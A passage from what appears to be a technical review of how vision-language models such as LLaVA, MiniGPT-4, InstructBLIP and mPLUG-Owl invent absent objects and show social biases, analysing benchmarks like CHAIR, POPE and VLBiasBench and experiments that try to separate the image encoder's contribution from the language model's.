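Per 100 words, the brief descriptions mention 1.5 objects that aren't in the image for mPLUG-Owl, 1.1 for LLaVA, 0.5 for InstructBLIP and 0.3 for MiniGPT-4. By this measure, InstructBLIP no longer does better than MiniGPT-4. At InstructBLIP's rate, 37% of its captions would mention an absent object if they were 100 words long.

Comparing errors per word is a little unfair to InstructBLIP, because a larger share of its words name objects. The two CHAIR scores imply that it named about 1.4 listed objects per caption, while MiniGPT-4 named about four in a text 15 times as long. InstructBLIP still made far fewer errors per object named, but that comparison favors short captions, which usually name only the most obvious things in a picture. Length probably explains a large part of InstructBLIP's lead, though these scores don't measure how much.

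Length doesn't explain the order of the other three, because MiniGPT-4 wrote the longest descriptions but its error rate was about half of LLaVA's or less on every measure. The estimated number of errors per word was also over 75% higher in LLaVA's and mPLUG-Owl's longer descriptions than in their short captions. This suggests they invent more once they have mentioned the obvious objects.

### Asking about one object at a time

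Li and colleagues designed POPE to avoid the problems of scoring captions. They asked six yes-or-no questions about each of 500 COCO pictures, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Three of the questions are about objects in the picture, and three are about absent ones.

POPE has three versions, which differ in how the researchers chose the absent objects. The random version uses randomly chosen objects. The popular version uses the objects most common across the whole set of pictures. The adversarial version uses those that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture. For a photograph of a man eating at a table, the three methods might produce a zebra, a car and a fork, respectively.

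The main score, F1, combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of present objects that get a "yes":

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A program that always answers "yes" is right on 1,500 of the 3,000 questions in each version. Its accuracy and precision are both 50%, its recall is 100%, and its F1 is $2 \times 0.5 \times 1 / 1.5$, or 66.7%. A model can therefore get an F1 in the high sixties without using the picture.

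| Model | Random: accuracy | Random: F1 | Random: "yes" answers | Adversarial: accuracy | Adversarial: F1 | Adversarial: "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50.0% | 66.7% | 100% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 100% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 53.3% | 68.1% | 96.2% | 50.7% | 66.8% | 98.7% |
| LLaVA | 54.4% | 68.7% | 95.4% | 50.8% | 67.0% | 99.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.8% | 78.9% | 54.8% | 66.6% | 71.4% | 66.7% |
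| InstructBLIP | 88.7% | 89.3% | 55.2% | 74.4% | 78.5% | 69.0% |

mPLUG-Owl and LLaVA scored almost exactly what constant agreement would earn. That shows a habit of answering "yes" but says little about how well they recognize objects. In its own descriptions, LLaVA named an absent object about one time in five, which is bad but far from claiming that every object is in every picture.

Li and colleagues also argue that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. Across four wordings of the question, LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%, while its $\text{CHAIR}_I$ ranged from 10.5% to 18.8% across four caption prompts. But LLaVA nearly always answers "yes", which gives an F1 of about 67% however the question is worded, so it was a poor choice for this comparison.

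The better evidence comes from models that do answer "no". MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 objects, and only five of these appeared in its captions. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects, and none appeared in its captions. For these two models, POPE answers and captions mostly agree.

### Objects that usually appear together

The three versions of POPE also show which absent objects mislead the models. Half the questions in each version concern objects labeled absent, and InstructBLIP's accuracy and recall imply that it answered "yes" for 16% of these objects in the random version, 31% in the popular version and 45% in the adversarial version. Some of these answers may have been right, because annotators missed some objects. But *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) relabeled the pictures and found that fewer than 10% of the adversarial "no" labels were wrong or ambiguous, which is too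 few to explain the whole increase.

Captions show a similar pattern. Li and colleagues found that COCO's ten most common objects made up about 55% of the objects that mPLUG-Owl invented in a typical picture, and 46% for both LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. If all 80 COCO objects were equally likely, the figure would be 12.5%. In pictures with a car, the ten objects that most often appear with cars made up 64% to 76% of the invented objects. These results overlap, since objects that are common everywhere also often appear with cars.

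Li and colleagues treat COCO's frequencies as a stand-in for the instruction data, much of which describes COCO pictures. That fits LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl, but MiniGPT-4's instruction set describes pictures from Conceptual Captions, and MiniGPT-4 shows the pattern as strongly as LLaVA does. In MiniGPT-4, the pattern could come from earlier training or from the language model, and these counts can't identify which.

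A model's own earlier words can also lead it to invent objects. Datta and Sundararaman checked whether each invented object was the one that appeared most often in the training data alongside an object the model had already named. This was true of 20% of LLaVA's invented objects and 16% of mPLUG-Owl's. However, if a model correctly mentions a table and then invents a chair, either the word "table" or the table in the image could have caused the error. A researcher could separate the two by editing the first half of a caption and having the model continue it.

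Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *VALOR-EVAL*, selected 50 pictures that each lacked an object usually seen with another object in the picture. Of the objects LLaVA-1.5 named, 84.5% were present in 50 randomly chosen pictures, but 72.1% were present in the selected ones. InstructBLIP's figure fell only from 76.5% to 74.5%. The selected pictures also contained more objects on average, which may also have made them harder to describe.

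Failure to detect the object explains only part of these errors. Shang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *From Pixels to Tokens*, attached an object detector to MiniGPT-v2's image encoder. The detector was right in 308 of the 499 cases where the full model answered a POPE question wrongly.

This kind of expectation could lead a model to invent different objects for men and women. Surfboards in COCO appear mostly with men, so a model trained on COCO might be more likely to invent one when describing a man on a beach than a woman. The gun that mPLUG-Owl invented in pictures of Black people could have a similar cause. CHAIR and POPE would not detect it because guns aren't among COCO's 80 object categories. Li and colleagues also did not report scores by the apparent group of the people shown.

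### Retraining on repaired descriptions

GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's 158,000 instruction examples without access to the pictures. In *HalluciDoctor*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2023) repaired these examples and retrained two models on them.

They first used software to estimate how often the data contained errors about objects, relations (such as a person riding a bicycle) and attributes (such as color). By this measure, 28% of the sentences named an absent object, 36% included a false relation and 34% a false attribute. In one example, the text said people had gathered to fly kites, but the picture showed them sitting and watching. MiniGPT-4's 3,500 descriptions had nearly as many errors, with absent objects in 23% of the sentences, although its developers had checked them by hand. Either that check missed many errors or the software overcounts, so these percentages are better for comparison than as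 exact error rates.

The repair had four steps. A parser split each description into small claims about objects, attributes and relations. ChatGPT wrote a question for each claim. Three vision-language models (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4) then answered the question from the picture. If $a$ is the original claim, $a^x$ is the answer from model $x$, and $B$ scores how well two answers agree, the claim's score is

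$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{x=1}^{3} B(a, a^x)$$

ChatGPT deleted any claim that scored below 0.5. This reduced the share of sentences that mentioned an object not in the image from 28% to 8%, and made the average description 9% shorter. A stricter cutoff of 0.9 removed so much correct text that models trained on the result did much worse on general questions.

The repair was better at removing invented objects than guesses about people. In one description of a girl reading, it deleted the mention of a bird but kept the statement that two teddy bears are probably related to her playtime, which can't be determined from the picture.

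Yu and colleagues also made an expanded set by pasting objects that models often invent into scenes where those objects rarely appear. They then trained MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl on each set and had them describe 500 new pictures in detail. The table gives the share of sentences with each kind of error.

| Model and training data | Absent object | False relation | False attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
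| MiniGPT-4, original LLaVA data | 35.0% | 34.8% | 26.3% |
| MiniGPT-4, repaired | 19.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| MiniGPT-4, repaired and expanded | 16.6% | 17.1% | 20.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl, original LLaVA data | 32.6% | 32.0% | 29.1% |
| mPLUG-Owl, repaired | 22.2% | 21.1% | 24.2% |
| mPLUG-Owl, repaired and expanded | 19.3% | 17.6% | 16.5% |

This is strong evidence that false statements in the instruction data cause some of the false statements in the answers. The original and repaired sets cover the same pictures and have the same number of examples, and each model kept its encoder, connector design and language model. For MiniGPT-4, the researchers retrained only the linear layer, so even a small part of a model can learn to produce false details.

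The sizes of the effects are less certain, because BLIP-2 helped both to find errors in the training data and to label the test pictures. A mistake BLIP-2 makes consistently could therefore lead to a bad deletion and also to a better score. POPE is a more independent check because people labeled its objects. On its adversarial version, MiniGPT-4's accuracy rose from 63.2% with the original data to 68.5% with the repaired data and 71.9% with the expanded data, a smaller improvement than the descriptions suggest.

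After repair, about a fifth of MiniGPT-4's sentences still mentioned something that was not in the image. These errors could come from mistakes left in the data, from earlier training or from the language model.

### Training models to answer "no"

A second experiment added examples in which the answer contradicts the user. For *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write LRV-Instruction, a set of 400,000 instructions. GPT-4 worked from about 21 short captions per picture, each describing one region, and kept its answers under 30 words.

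Many of the instructions are negative, meaning they assume something false. Some mention an object that isn't in the image. Others give an object or person in the image the wrong attributes, for example by asking about a woman's blue pants when she is wearing something else. A third kind has a wrong name, date or event. The correct answer points out the mistake. The researchers removed all questions about facial expressions because the captions didn't record them.

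They retrained MiniGPT-4 on this set and mPLUG-Owl on it in place of LLaVA's data. On MME questions whose correct answer is "no", MiniGPT-4's accuracy rose from 54% to 68% and mPLUG-Owl's from 55% to 78%. Accuracy on the "yes" questions also rose, by five and seven points, so the models had not simply switched from always answering "yes" to always answering "no".

After retraining, mPLUG-Owl's accuracy on POPE rose from 52% to 86% in the random version, but only from 60% to 65% in the adversarial one. Li and colleagues had measured 51% for the original model in the adversarial version, which would make the adversarial gain larger. With either starting figure, retraining helped much more with rejecting unlikely objects than likely ones.

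The new set differs from LLaVA's in size, answer length and source captions, as well as in its negative instructions, so any of these could have helped. The researchers therefore also varied the proportion of positive and negative instructions. A model trained on equal numbers of each did best overall and got 92% of the positive test questions right. One trained only on negative instructions got 10% of them right, because it had learned to deny nearly everything.

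For descriptions of people, the second kind of negative instruction is the most relevant. GPT-4 graded the answers from 0 to 10 for accuracy:

| Model | Absent object | Real object or person, wrong attribute |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| InstructBLIP | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl, retrained | 8.9 | 6.5 |

InstructBLIP did best of the original models when the prompt mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, but did worse than MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl when the object was there and the prompt got its details wrong. A good POPE score therefore doesn't reliably show whether a model will correct a user who misdescribes someone's clothes.

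Better answers to questions also don't guarantee better descriptions. When Yu and colleagues tested LRV-Instruction with MiniGPT-4, the share of sentences naming an absent object fell to 24.9%, from 35.0% with LLaVA's data. With mPLUG-Owl, the share fell only from 32.6% to 30.8%, and the rate of false attributes rose from 29.1% to 32.1%. Yu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the result is plausible, since training on answers of under 30 words does little to prepare a model for writing long descriptions.

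### Actions, clothes and feelings

A few tests focus on details about people. *Verb Mirage* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested models on actions using HICO, a set of 47,000 pictures labeled with what people are doing. The questions kept the object and changed the verb. If someone in the picture is holding a cup, the model has to answer both "Is someone holding a cup?" and "Is someone washing a cup?"

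| Model | Precision | Recall | "Yes" to actions not taking place |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 97% | 71% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 47% | 96% | 54% |
| InstructBLIP | 56% | 87% | 35% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 58% | 94% | 34% |

The last column is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, which imply that about a third of the questions had the answer "yes". LLaVA-1.5 agreed with most of the false actions, even though it does well on POPE. The models also tended to accept common verbs such as "hold" and "ride" when they were false, and to reject rare ones that were true, the same pattern as with common objects. Wang and colleagues counted four to ten times as many nouns as verbs in several widely used training sets, which may be part of the reason.

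A photograph can also leave it unclear what someone is doing. A person holding a cup over a sink may or may not be washing it, but a yes-or-no test has to count one answer as wrong.

Qiu and colleagues used two scores for clothing and the number of people. Faithfulness is the share of the details in a description that are correct. Coverage is the share of the annotated details that the description mentions. If annotators recorded four garments on a man and a model mentions one of them correctly and one wrongly, its faithfulness is 50% and its coverage 25%. The table compares these scores for people with scores for the color and number of ordinary objects.

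| Model | People: faithfulness | People: coverage | Objects: faithfulness | Objects: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 47.1% | 9.3% | 72.0% | 23.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 43.3% | 12.1% | 74.6% | 37.8% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 38.9% | 11.6% | 64.5% | 17.9% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 39.7% | 16.2% | 79.9% | 32.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 38.8% | 16.0% | 75.1% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4V | 34.7% | 23.8% | 78.5% | 36.3% |

All ten models in the study were less faithful about people than about objects. Emu2 was the most faithful about people, at 54.3%, but it mentioned only 1.9% of the annotated details, much as InstructBLIP did well on CHAIR by writing very little. The test has only 34 pictures of people and 27 of objects, and the people may have had more details to get wrong. The gap is large and consistent enough to take seriously, but the exact scores are not reliable.

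Feelings and intentions have received less attention. *EmotionHallucer* (2025) describes itself as the first benchmark for invented emotions. *Human-MME* (2025) covers a wider range of questions about people and includes newer models. The table gives the accuracy of some of these models on three kinds of question. The questions about interactions cover people and objects across several pictures.

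| Model | Intention | Emotion | Interaction with objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.1% | 65.3% | 60.6% |
| InternVL3-78B | 86.7% | 67.7% | 65.5% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 86.9% | 65.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.5% | 60.1% | 47.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-72B | 77.0% | 54.6% | 43.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.5% | 50.4% | 44.2% |

These scores show that current models often choose the wrong emotion when they have to choose one, but not how often they mention feelings without being asked. A high score also doesn't prove that a model avoids unsupported claims, since a smile doesn't establish that someone is happy. Training on suitable examples seems to help with such questions. In *MHPR*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples about people's appearance, clothing, poses and relationships, and report that it came close to much larger models on their test.

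### Current models, and where POPE stops being useful

POPE scores differed clearly among the 2023 models but differ little among newer ones. Neuhaus and Hein tested 17 open models, including versions of InternVL2.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Ovis2, and all had average F1 scores between 85.7% and 90.1%.

Error rates in the labels are as large as the differences between these models. Two people rechecked the pictures and found that 9.3% of the objects labeled as present were absent and another 13.8% were ambiguous, such as a teddy bear labeled as a bear. Among the objects labeled as absent, 1.7% were present and 4.3% were ambiguous. Some of these were people in the background or behind glass, so a model that correctly reported a person was scored as having invented one.

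These error rates limit what even a perfect model could score. Its F1 would be about 94% if its answers matched the original label in every ambiguous case, and about 84% if they never did. All 17 models scored within that range, so POPE can't establish which one identifies objects best. The same applies to the image encoders An and colleagues compared, whose POPE scores were less than a point apart.

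With corrected labels and no ambiguous questions, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth in the ranking, while InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The old labels had favored models that often answer "yes", because many of the wrong labels were "yes". Neuhaus and Hein note that scores are close to the maximum even on the corrected test, and recommend also using harder tests such as DASH-B, which has the same design but more misleading absent objects.

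Models still differ clearly in their detailed descriptions. Lai and colleagues had models describe COCO pictures in detail and calculated the share of named objects that were not in the picture. The share was 22.3% for LLaVA-1.5 and 10.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Lengthening or shortening the prompt changed Qwen3-VL-8B's share by less than a percentage point and raised LLaVA-1.5's to at most 25.5%.

Although Qwen3-VL had half the error rate of LLaVA-1.5, each of its descriptions might contain as many invented objects. It took about ten times as long to write an answer, so its descriptions were probably much longer. LLaVA-RLAIF-V, a LLaVA model trained further on feedback about its answers, had the lowest error rate in the study, at 6.7%.

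## Experiments that separate the image encoder from the language model

Retraining MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl on corrected descriptions showed that instruction data causes some invented details. Stereotypes are harder to trace. When a model calls a woman in scrubs a "nurse", the image encoder may already represent her picture much as it represents pictures of nurses. Or the encoder may pass on only that she looks like a woman, and the language model then supplies the job.

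The contributions of the two parts do not simply add up. Suppose the encoder and connector convey a person's perceived gender correctly with probability $a$. The language model writes "nurse" 70% of the time when the image tokens indicate a woman and 30% of the time when they indicate a man. The gap between women and men in the output is then

$$(2a - 1)(0.7 - 0.3)$$

If $a$ is 0.96, the gap is 37 percentage points. If $a$ is 0.5, the gap is zero, although the language model is as biased as before. A poor encoder can therefore hide a biased language model, and the gap can't be split into a percentage caused by each part. Researchers can still measure the effect of changing one part while keeping the other.

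### InstructBLIP and BLIP-2 with different language models

InstructBLIP allows an unusually close comparison of language models, because its developers used the same frozen image encoder in every version but paired it with FlanT5 in some and Vicuna in others. *VLBiasBench* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these versions, along with twelve other open models and two commercial ones. Its 46,848 images, generated with Stable Diffusion XL, cover nine kinds of bias, including age, disability, gender, race and religion, plus two combinations of these kinds.

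Most of their multiple-choice questions pair a picture of a person with a written context. In one, the context says that the writer saw the person outside a Walmart, trying to book a cab on Uber, and the question is whether it is suitable for the person to use the phone. Neither the picture nor the context answers this, so the correct choice is "Undetermined". Another version adds that the person was advising others on how to use mobile phones. The only options are then yes and no, and yes is correct. For a picture of an older man, MiniGPT-4 still answered no, and added that he might not be familiar with smartphones.

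| Model and language model | All questions | Context settles the answer | Context leaves it open | Replies outside the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, OPT (7B) | 30.3% | 43.5% | 4.9% | 19% |
| BLIP-2, FlanT5 (3B) | 63.3% | 88.3% | 15.0% | under 1% |
| InstructBLIP, FlanT5 (3B) | 63.2% | 90.2% | 10.9% | under 1% |
| InstructBLIP, FlanT5 (11B) | 70.9% | 91.3% | 31.5% | under 1% |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna (13B) | 43.3% | 63.7% | 3.9% | under 1% |
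| LLaVA-1.5, Vicuna (13B) | 56.4% | 71.0% | 28.2% | under 1% |
| MiniGPT-4, Vicuna (13B) | 39.6% | 43.7% | 31.7% | 24% |
| Random choice | 44% | 50% | 33% | 0% |

The first three columns of figures show accuracy. The last column shows the share of replies that were neither "yes", "no" nor a correct "Undetermined", calculated from the published accuracies and the shares of "yes" and "no" answers. MiniGPT-4, for example, answered "yes" 30.0% of the time and "no" 35.3%, which leaves 34.7%. About 34% of the questions have "Undetermined" as the correct answer, and MiniGPT-4 got 31.7% of those right, or 10.9% of all its replies. Subtracting these leaves 24%.

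On the gender questions, InstructBLIP got 67.2% right with the larger FlanT5 and 43.7% with Vicuna. A low score can reflect bias or a failure to follow the answer format. Format failures explain a good part of the low scores for MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 with OPT, but not for InstructBLIP with Vicuna, which almost always chose one of the listed options. It scored low because it answered "yes" or "no" 98% of the time, although neither was correct for a third of the questions.

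The 23-point difference on gender questions is weak evidence that Vicuna is more sexist than FlanT5. A model with a habit of answering "yes" or "no" may do so for every group, and accuracy doesn't measure whether the wrong answers follow a stereotype. The Vicuna version also had trouble reading the questions, whatever stereotypes it has learned. When the context settled the answer, it was right only 64% of the time, and guessing would get 50%.

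Some of the open contexts also hint at an answer. In one, an elderly person walks home slowly, and the question is whether this person has difficulty walking. Slow walking is some evidence of difficulty at any age, so a model may answer "yes" without relying on a stereotype about old people. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such hints may have lowered the scores.

The choice of language model still had a large effect on accuracy. Replacing FlanT5 with OPT in BLIP-2 cut accuracy by more than half. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP scored almost the same with the smaller FlanT5, although only InstructBLIP had been tuned to follow instructions about images, using 13 datasets. Google had already tuned FlanT5 on many text tasks phrased as instructions, so the skill needed for this test probably came from the language model.

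### When the evidence is in the picture

In a smaller set of questions, the context that settles the answer is in the picture instead of the text. InstructBLIP answered 78% of these correctly with the larger FlanT5 and 71% with Vicuna. On the matching questions with the context in the text, it answered 94% and 65% correctly. The two versions were thus nearly equal at using evidence from their shared image encoder, and most of the earlier difference came from reading the text.

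The two still differed widely when the picture left the answer open. FlanT5 correctly chose "Undetermined" 41% of the time and Vicuna only 6%. This result is more relevant to the woman in scrubs, because her picture doesn't show her job. It suggests that the language model strongly affects whether a vision-language model guesses, even when the encoder is the same.

FlanT5 was less cautious, however, when the written questions included extra wording meant to induce a biased answer. Its accuracy on open questions fell from 44% to 19%.

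Wang and colleagues also replaced the generated faces with photographs from FairFace in the written questions about race and gender. Accuracy changed by less than one point for both InstructBLIP versions. The researchers take such results as evidence that generated pictures can stand in for real ones. But the change could also be small because the face hardly affected the answers, since the written context contains most of the information. MiniGPT-4 with the larger Vicuna gained 13 to 15 points from the same replacement, so the type of picture mattered for at least one model.

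### Larger language models and more even stories

The other part of VLBiasBench asks for stories. The prompt tells the model to use the person's characteristics, including their race, gender or religion, and to write with some emotion. A program called VADER then scores each story from −1 for negative to 1 for positive, using a word list and a set of rules. If $\bar{s}_g$ is the average score for group $g$, the measure of bias is

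$$\text{range} = \max_g \bar{s}_g - \min_g \bar{s}_g$$

| Model and language model | Race | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, FlanT5 (3B) | 0.225 | 0.091 | 0.182 |
| InstructBLIP, FlanT5 (11B) | 0.014 | 0.026 | 0.165 |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna (13B) | 0.126 | 0.053 | 0.091 |
| MiniGPT-4, Vicuna (7B) | 0.147 | 0.139 | 0.136 |
| MiniGPT-4, Vicuna (13B) | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.097 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Vicuna (7B) | 0.065 | 0.078 | 0.092 |
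| LLaVA-1.5, Vicuna (13B) | 0.044 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| BLIP-2, OPT (3B) | 0.185 | 0.135 | 0.196 |
| BLIP-2, OPT (7B) | 0.124 | 0.214 | 0.249 |
| Shikra, Vicuna (7B) | 0.146 | 0.226 | 0.204 |

InstructBLIP with the smaller FlanT5 was among the best models on multiple-choice questions, but its stories had the largest racial gap of any model's. With the larger FlanT5, the gap almost disappeared. People who rated a sample of the texts for racial bias from 0 to 4 also found a difference, giving the smaller version 2.2 and the larger one 0.3, but their ratings don't explain it. The larger version may treat groups more evenly, or it may write answers in which bias is less likely to appear. Wang and colleagues found that some models, such as BLIP-2 with the smaller FlanT5, looked less biased because they answered too briefly or didn't do what the question asked.

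The ranking of FlanT5 and Vicuna also depends on the question. InstructBLIP's gap for religion was smaller with Vicuna than with either FlanT5 model. But when Wang and colleagues asked who should do the work in a picture, occupations differed much more in how male or female the wording was with Vicuna (a spread of 0.169) than with the larger FlanT5 (0.031).

The size of the language model had a more consistent effect. MiniGPT-4's two versions share an encoder, a Q-Former and a training method, and differ mainly in the size of Vicuna. The racial and gender gaps were about half as large in the version with the larger Vicuna. With larger language models, all three gaps also shrank in LLaVA-1.5 and in InstructBLIP with FlanT5, but two of them grew in BLIP-2 with OPT.

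This conflicts with GenderBias-VL, in which the larger LLaVA-1.5 was more biased than the smaller one, and with the 22-model study, which found the most widespread occupational gaps in recent, capable models. Wang and colleagues tested eight newer open models on a tenth of their questions and found generally less bias than in the early ones. The tests measure different things. A model that writes about everyone in the same cheerful tone but describes only the women as nurses would have a low VADER range and a high occupational bias score. GenderBias-VL also makes weak models that ignore the picture look less biased than they are.

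### LLaVA-1.6 with Vicuna and with Mistral

The 22 models tested in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* include four versions of LLaVA-1.6. The two versions that use Vicuna were among the less biased models for occupations. The version that uses Mistral, which has 7 billion parameters, had significant gender gaps for 72% of occupations, and the version that uses Hermes, which has 34 billion, had them for 80%.

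Mistral and the smaller Vicuna are the best comparison because they are the same size. Hermes is nearly five times as large, so its result could be due to size, training or both.

In the same study, each LLaVA-1.6 version identified perceived gender correctly about 96% of the time, so they have the same $a$ in the simple model at the start of this section. Poor recognition of gender therefore can't explain why the Vicuna versions had fewer occupational gaps. The difference must lie in how the models connect gender with jobs, and the language model is the most obvious place for that. However, the comparison isolates the language model only if LLaVA's developers used the same encoder and training data for every version.

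In another experiment from the same study, the researchers retrained only the language model in five vision-language models, so that it gave "yes" and "no" equal probability when asked about traits, skills and jobs. The average share of test occupations with a significant gap fell from 56% to 29%. This is causal evidence that changing the language model can reduce bias in the output. It doesn't show that the bias began there, because retraining can also suppress a stereotype that comes from the encoder.

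### Comparing a model with its own language model

Howard and colleagues compared each open model with the language model it was built on. They replaced the picture with the words "You are looking at a picture of a", followed by the person's group and occupation, and asked the language model for five keywords. They then calculated MaxToxicity as they had for the answers about pictures, taking the difference between the highest and lowest toxicity scores within a matched set.

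The correlation between a model's toxicity and its backbone's ranged from 0.50 for LLaVA-Gemma to 0.77 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Squaring these figures shows that a linear relationship accounts for 25% and 59% of the variation in toxicity, respectively. Much of the variation therefore has other causes, even in the model that follows its backbone most closely.

The correlations may also overstate what a model inherits. Perspective scored both sets of answers, so any tendency to rate words about body size as toxic would appear in both. Different language models also learn from similar web text. If LLaVA-1.5's scores correlated as well with those of Gemma, the language model inside LLaVA-Gemma, as with those of its own language model, the correlation would reflect stereotypes common to many models rather than inheritance from one backbone. Howard and colleagues could test this by correlating each model's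 scores with those of the other models' backbones.

The size of the toxicity gaps gives more specific information. LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP both use a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, and the published figures imply the same backbone scores for both. The table shows the 90th percentile of MaxToxicity.

| Attributes varied | Vicuna, text only | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
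| Physical characteristics and race | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Physical characteristics and gender | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

InstructBLIP stayed close to its backbone, while LLaVA-1.5 exceeded it in every row. This may be because InstructBLIP's developers kept Vicuna frozen, whereas LLaVA's developers trained it on instructions written by GPT-4. But LLaVA-1.5 also has a different encoder and sends the language model 576 image tokens instead of 32, so the table can't identify the cause. A version of LLaVA-1.5 with a frozen language model would help separate these explanations.

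The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and BakLLaVA also scored higher than their backbones, by 0.16 and 0.14 on the sets that vary physical characteristics and gender. LLaVA-Gemma scored slightly lower than its backbone on those sets and 0.07 lower where physical characteristics varied with race. Howard and colleagues conclude that training a vision-language model generally increases toxicity. But their experiment changes the input as well as the training. The text names the group outright, while the model has to recognize it in the picture, which also shows clothes, an expression and a setting. Calling someone "obese" in the prompt could itself make an offensive keyword more or less likely.

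### Llama 3.2 with the picture removed

Testing a finished model without the picture avoids one of these problems, since the language model stays the same. Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.2 Vision in *VIGNETTE*. Their test contains more than 30 million generated pictures, each with two people side by side. The people differ in attributes such as nationality, religion or age, and many are doing one of 75 activities, such as cooking or programming.

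The four types of question ask what each person is doing, who is better at the activity, who is dishonest and who should get a job. For a picture of a man and a woman cooking, the last type asks which of them to hire as a cook.

Raj and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 the hiring questions with and without pictures. With pictures, the model chose British, Scottish, European and Hispanic people more often, and Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Pakistani people less often. They conclude that the visual part of the model favors Europeans and is biased against Asians.

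The comparison is good evidence that adding pictures changed the choices. It is weaker evidence of unfairness to Asians, because it gives the direction of the change but not how often the model chose Asian candidates from text alone. If Llama 3.2 chose the Thai candidate 60% of the time from text and 52% with the picture, the picture would have made the choices more even. This is plausible because the three models in the study, taken together, chose Asian and Indonesian people more often than white people in the hiring questions.

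The models' other answers often showed the opposite pattern. They more often picked Asian, Indian and Middle Eastern people as struggling with an activity, even though they chose some of the same groups for jobs. An experiment comparing answers with and without pictures might therefore give a different result if it asked who was struggling instead of whom to hire.

Nationality is also a difficult attribute for this method. The word "Scottish" is clear in a text prompt, but a face doesn't show whether someone is Scottish or English. The image generator, FLUX, has to add other visual cues, perhaps stereotyped clothes, and the vision-language model has to recognise them. The effect of the picture could come from the encoder, from FLUX's images or from confusion about which person is which. Raj and colleagues say they confirmed the trends with a second generator and with real pictures, but accept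 that they can't fully separate the generator's bias from the model's.

Most of this difficulty does not arise with gender. In GenderBias-VL, gender words and gendered appearance led to similar stereotypes about jobs, whereas for nationality in Llama 3.2, words and pictures can lead to different choices.

### Retraining one side and freezing the other

In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) retrained the image side of a model while freezing the text side, then did the reverse. If retraining one side reduced gender bias more, they counted that side as the more biased.

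The experiments started with the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. The training images came from CelebA-Dialog, a set of celebrity photographs with captions about bangs, glasses, beards, smiles and age. The main experiment used training photographs of people whose features were atypical for their gender.

They then tested CLIP on VisoGender, which has photographs of people at work. Some show one person with an object connected to the job, and others show a worker with another person. CLIP has to assign the correct gender, and the measure of bias is the difference in accuracy between men and women:

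$$\text{gap} = |A_{\text{men}} - A_{\text{women}}|$$

| Side retrained | One person: men | One person: women | Two people: men | Two people: women | Two people: published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Text | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Image | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.07 |

The published gap for the unchanged model is 0.30, but its two accuracies differ by 0.24. With either figure, retraining the image side reduced the gap more than retraining the text side did.

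This shows what retraining each part does, but not that the image encoder was the source of the bias. The captions in the training data include words such as "he" and "she", so CLIP may have become better at recognizing gender. That would fit the one-person photographs, where accuracy for men rose from 0.91 to 0.97 and accuracy for women stayed the same. To test this, Kavuri and colleagues could retrain CLIP on an equal number of ordinary CelebA photographs. If the gap shrank just as much, the unusual features would not be the reason it shrank.

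Their other two methods give less consistent results. One used about a third of the data, selected automatically. On the two-person photographs, retraining the image side reduced the gap only from 0.30 to 0.27, and retraining both sides increased it to 0.34. The other method tried to subtract from CLIP's weights the effect of training on stereotypical examples. On the text side, it produced a gap of 0.08, but only because accuracy had fallen to 10% for men and 2% for women, which left little room for a larger gap.

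Kavuri and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for PaliGemma 2, a Google model that writes text about pictures, attributing more of the bias to the text side. The two results are compatible because the models have different text sides. In CLIP it is a small network that turns captions into vectors, which LLaVA's developers left out when they borrowed CLIP's image encoder. In PaliGemma 2 it is a language model that writes the answer, which makes PaliGemma 2 the closer guide to LLaVA, InstructBLIP and their successors. The CLIP result is still relevant to them because it suggests that biased gender recognition can depend on the image encoder, though ViT-B/32 uses larger patches than LLaVA's ViT-L/14 and may represent people differently.

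### Similar parts, different training

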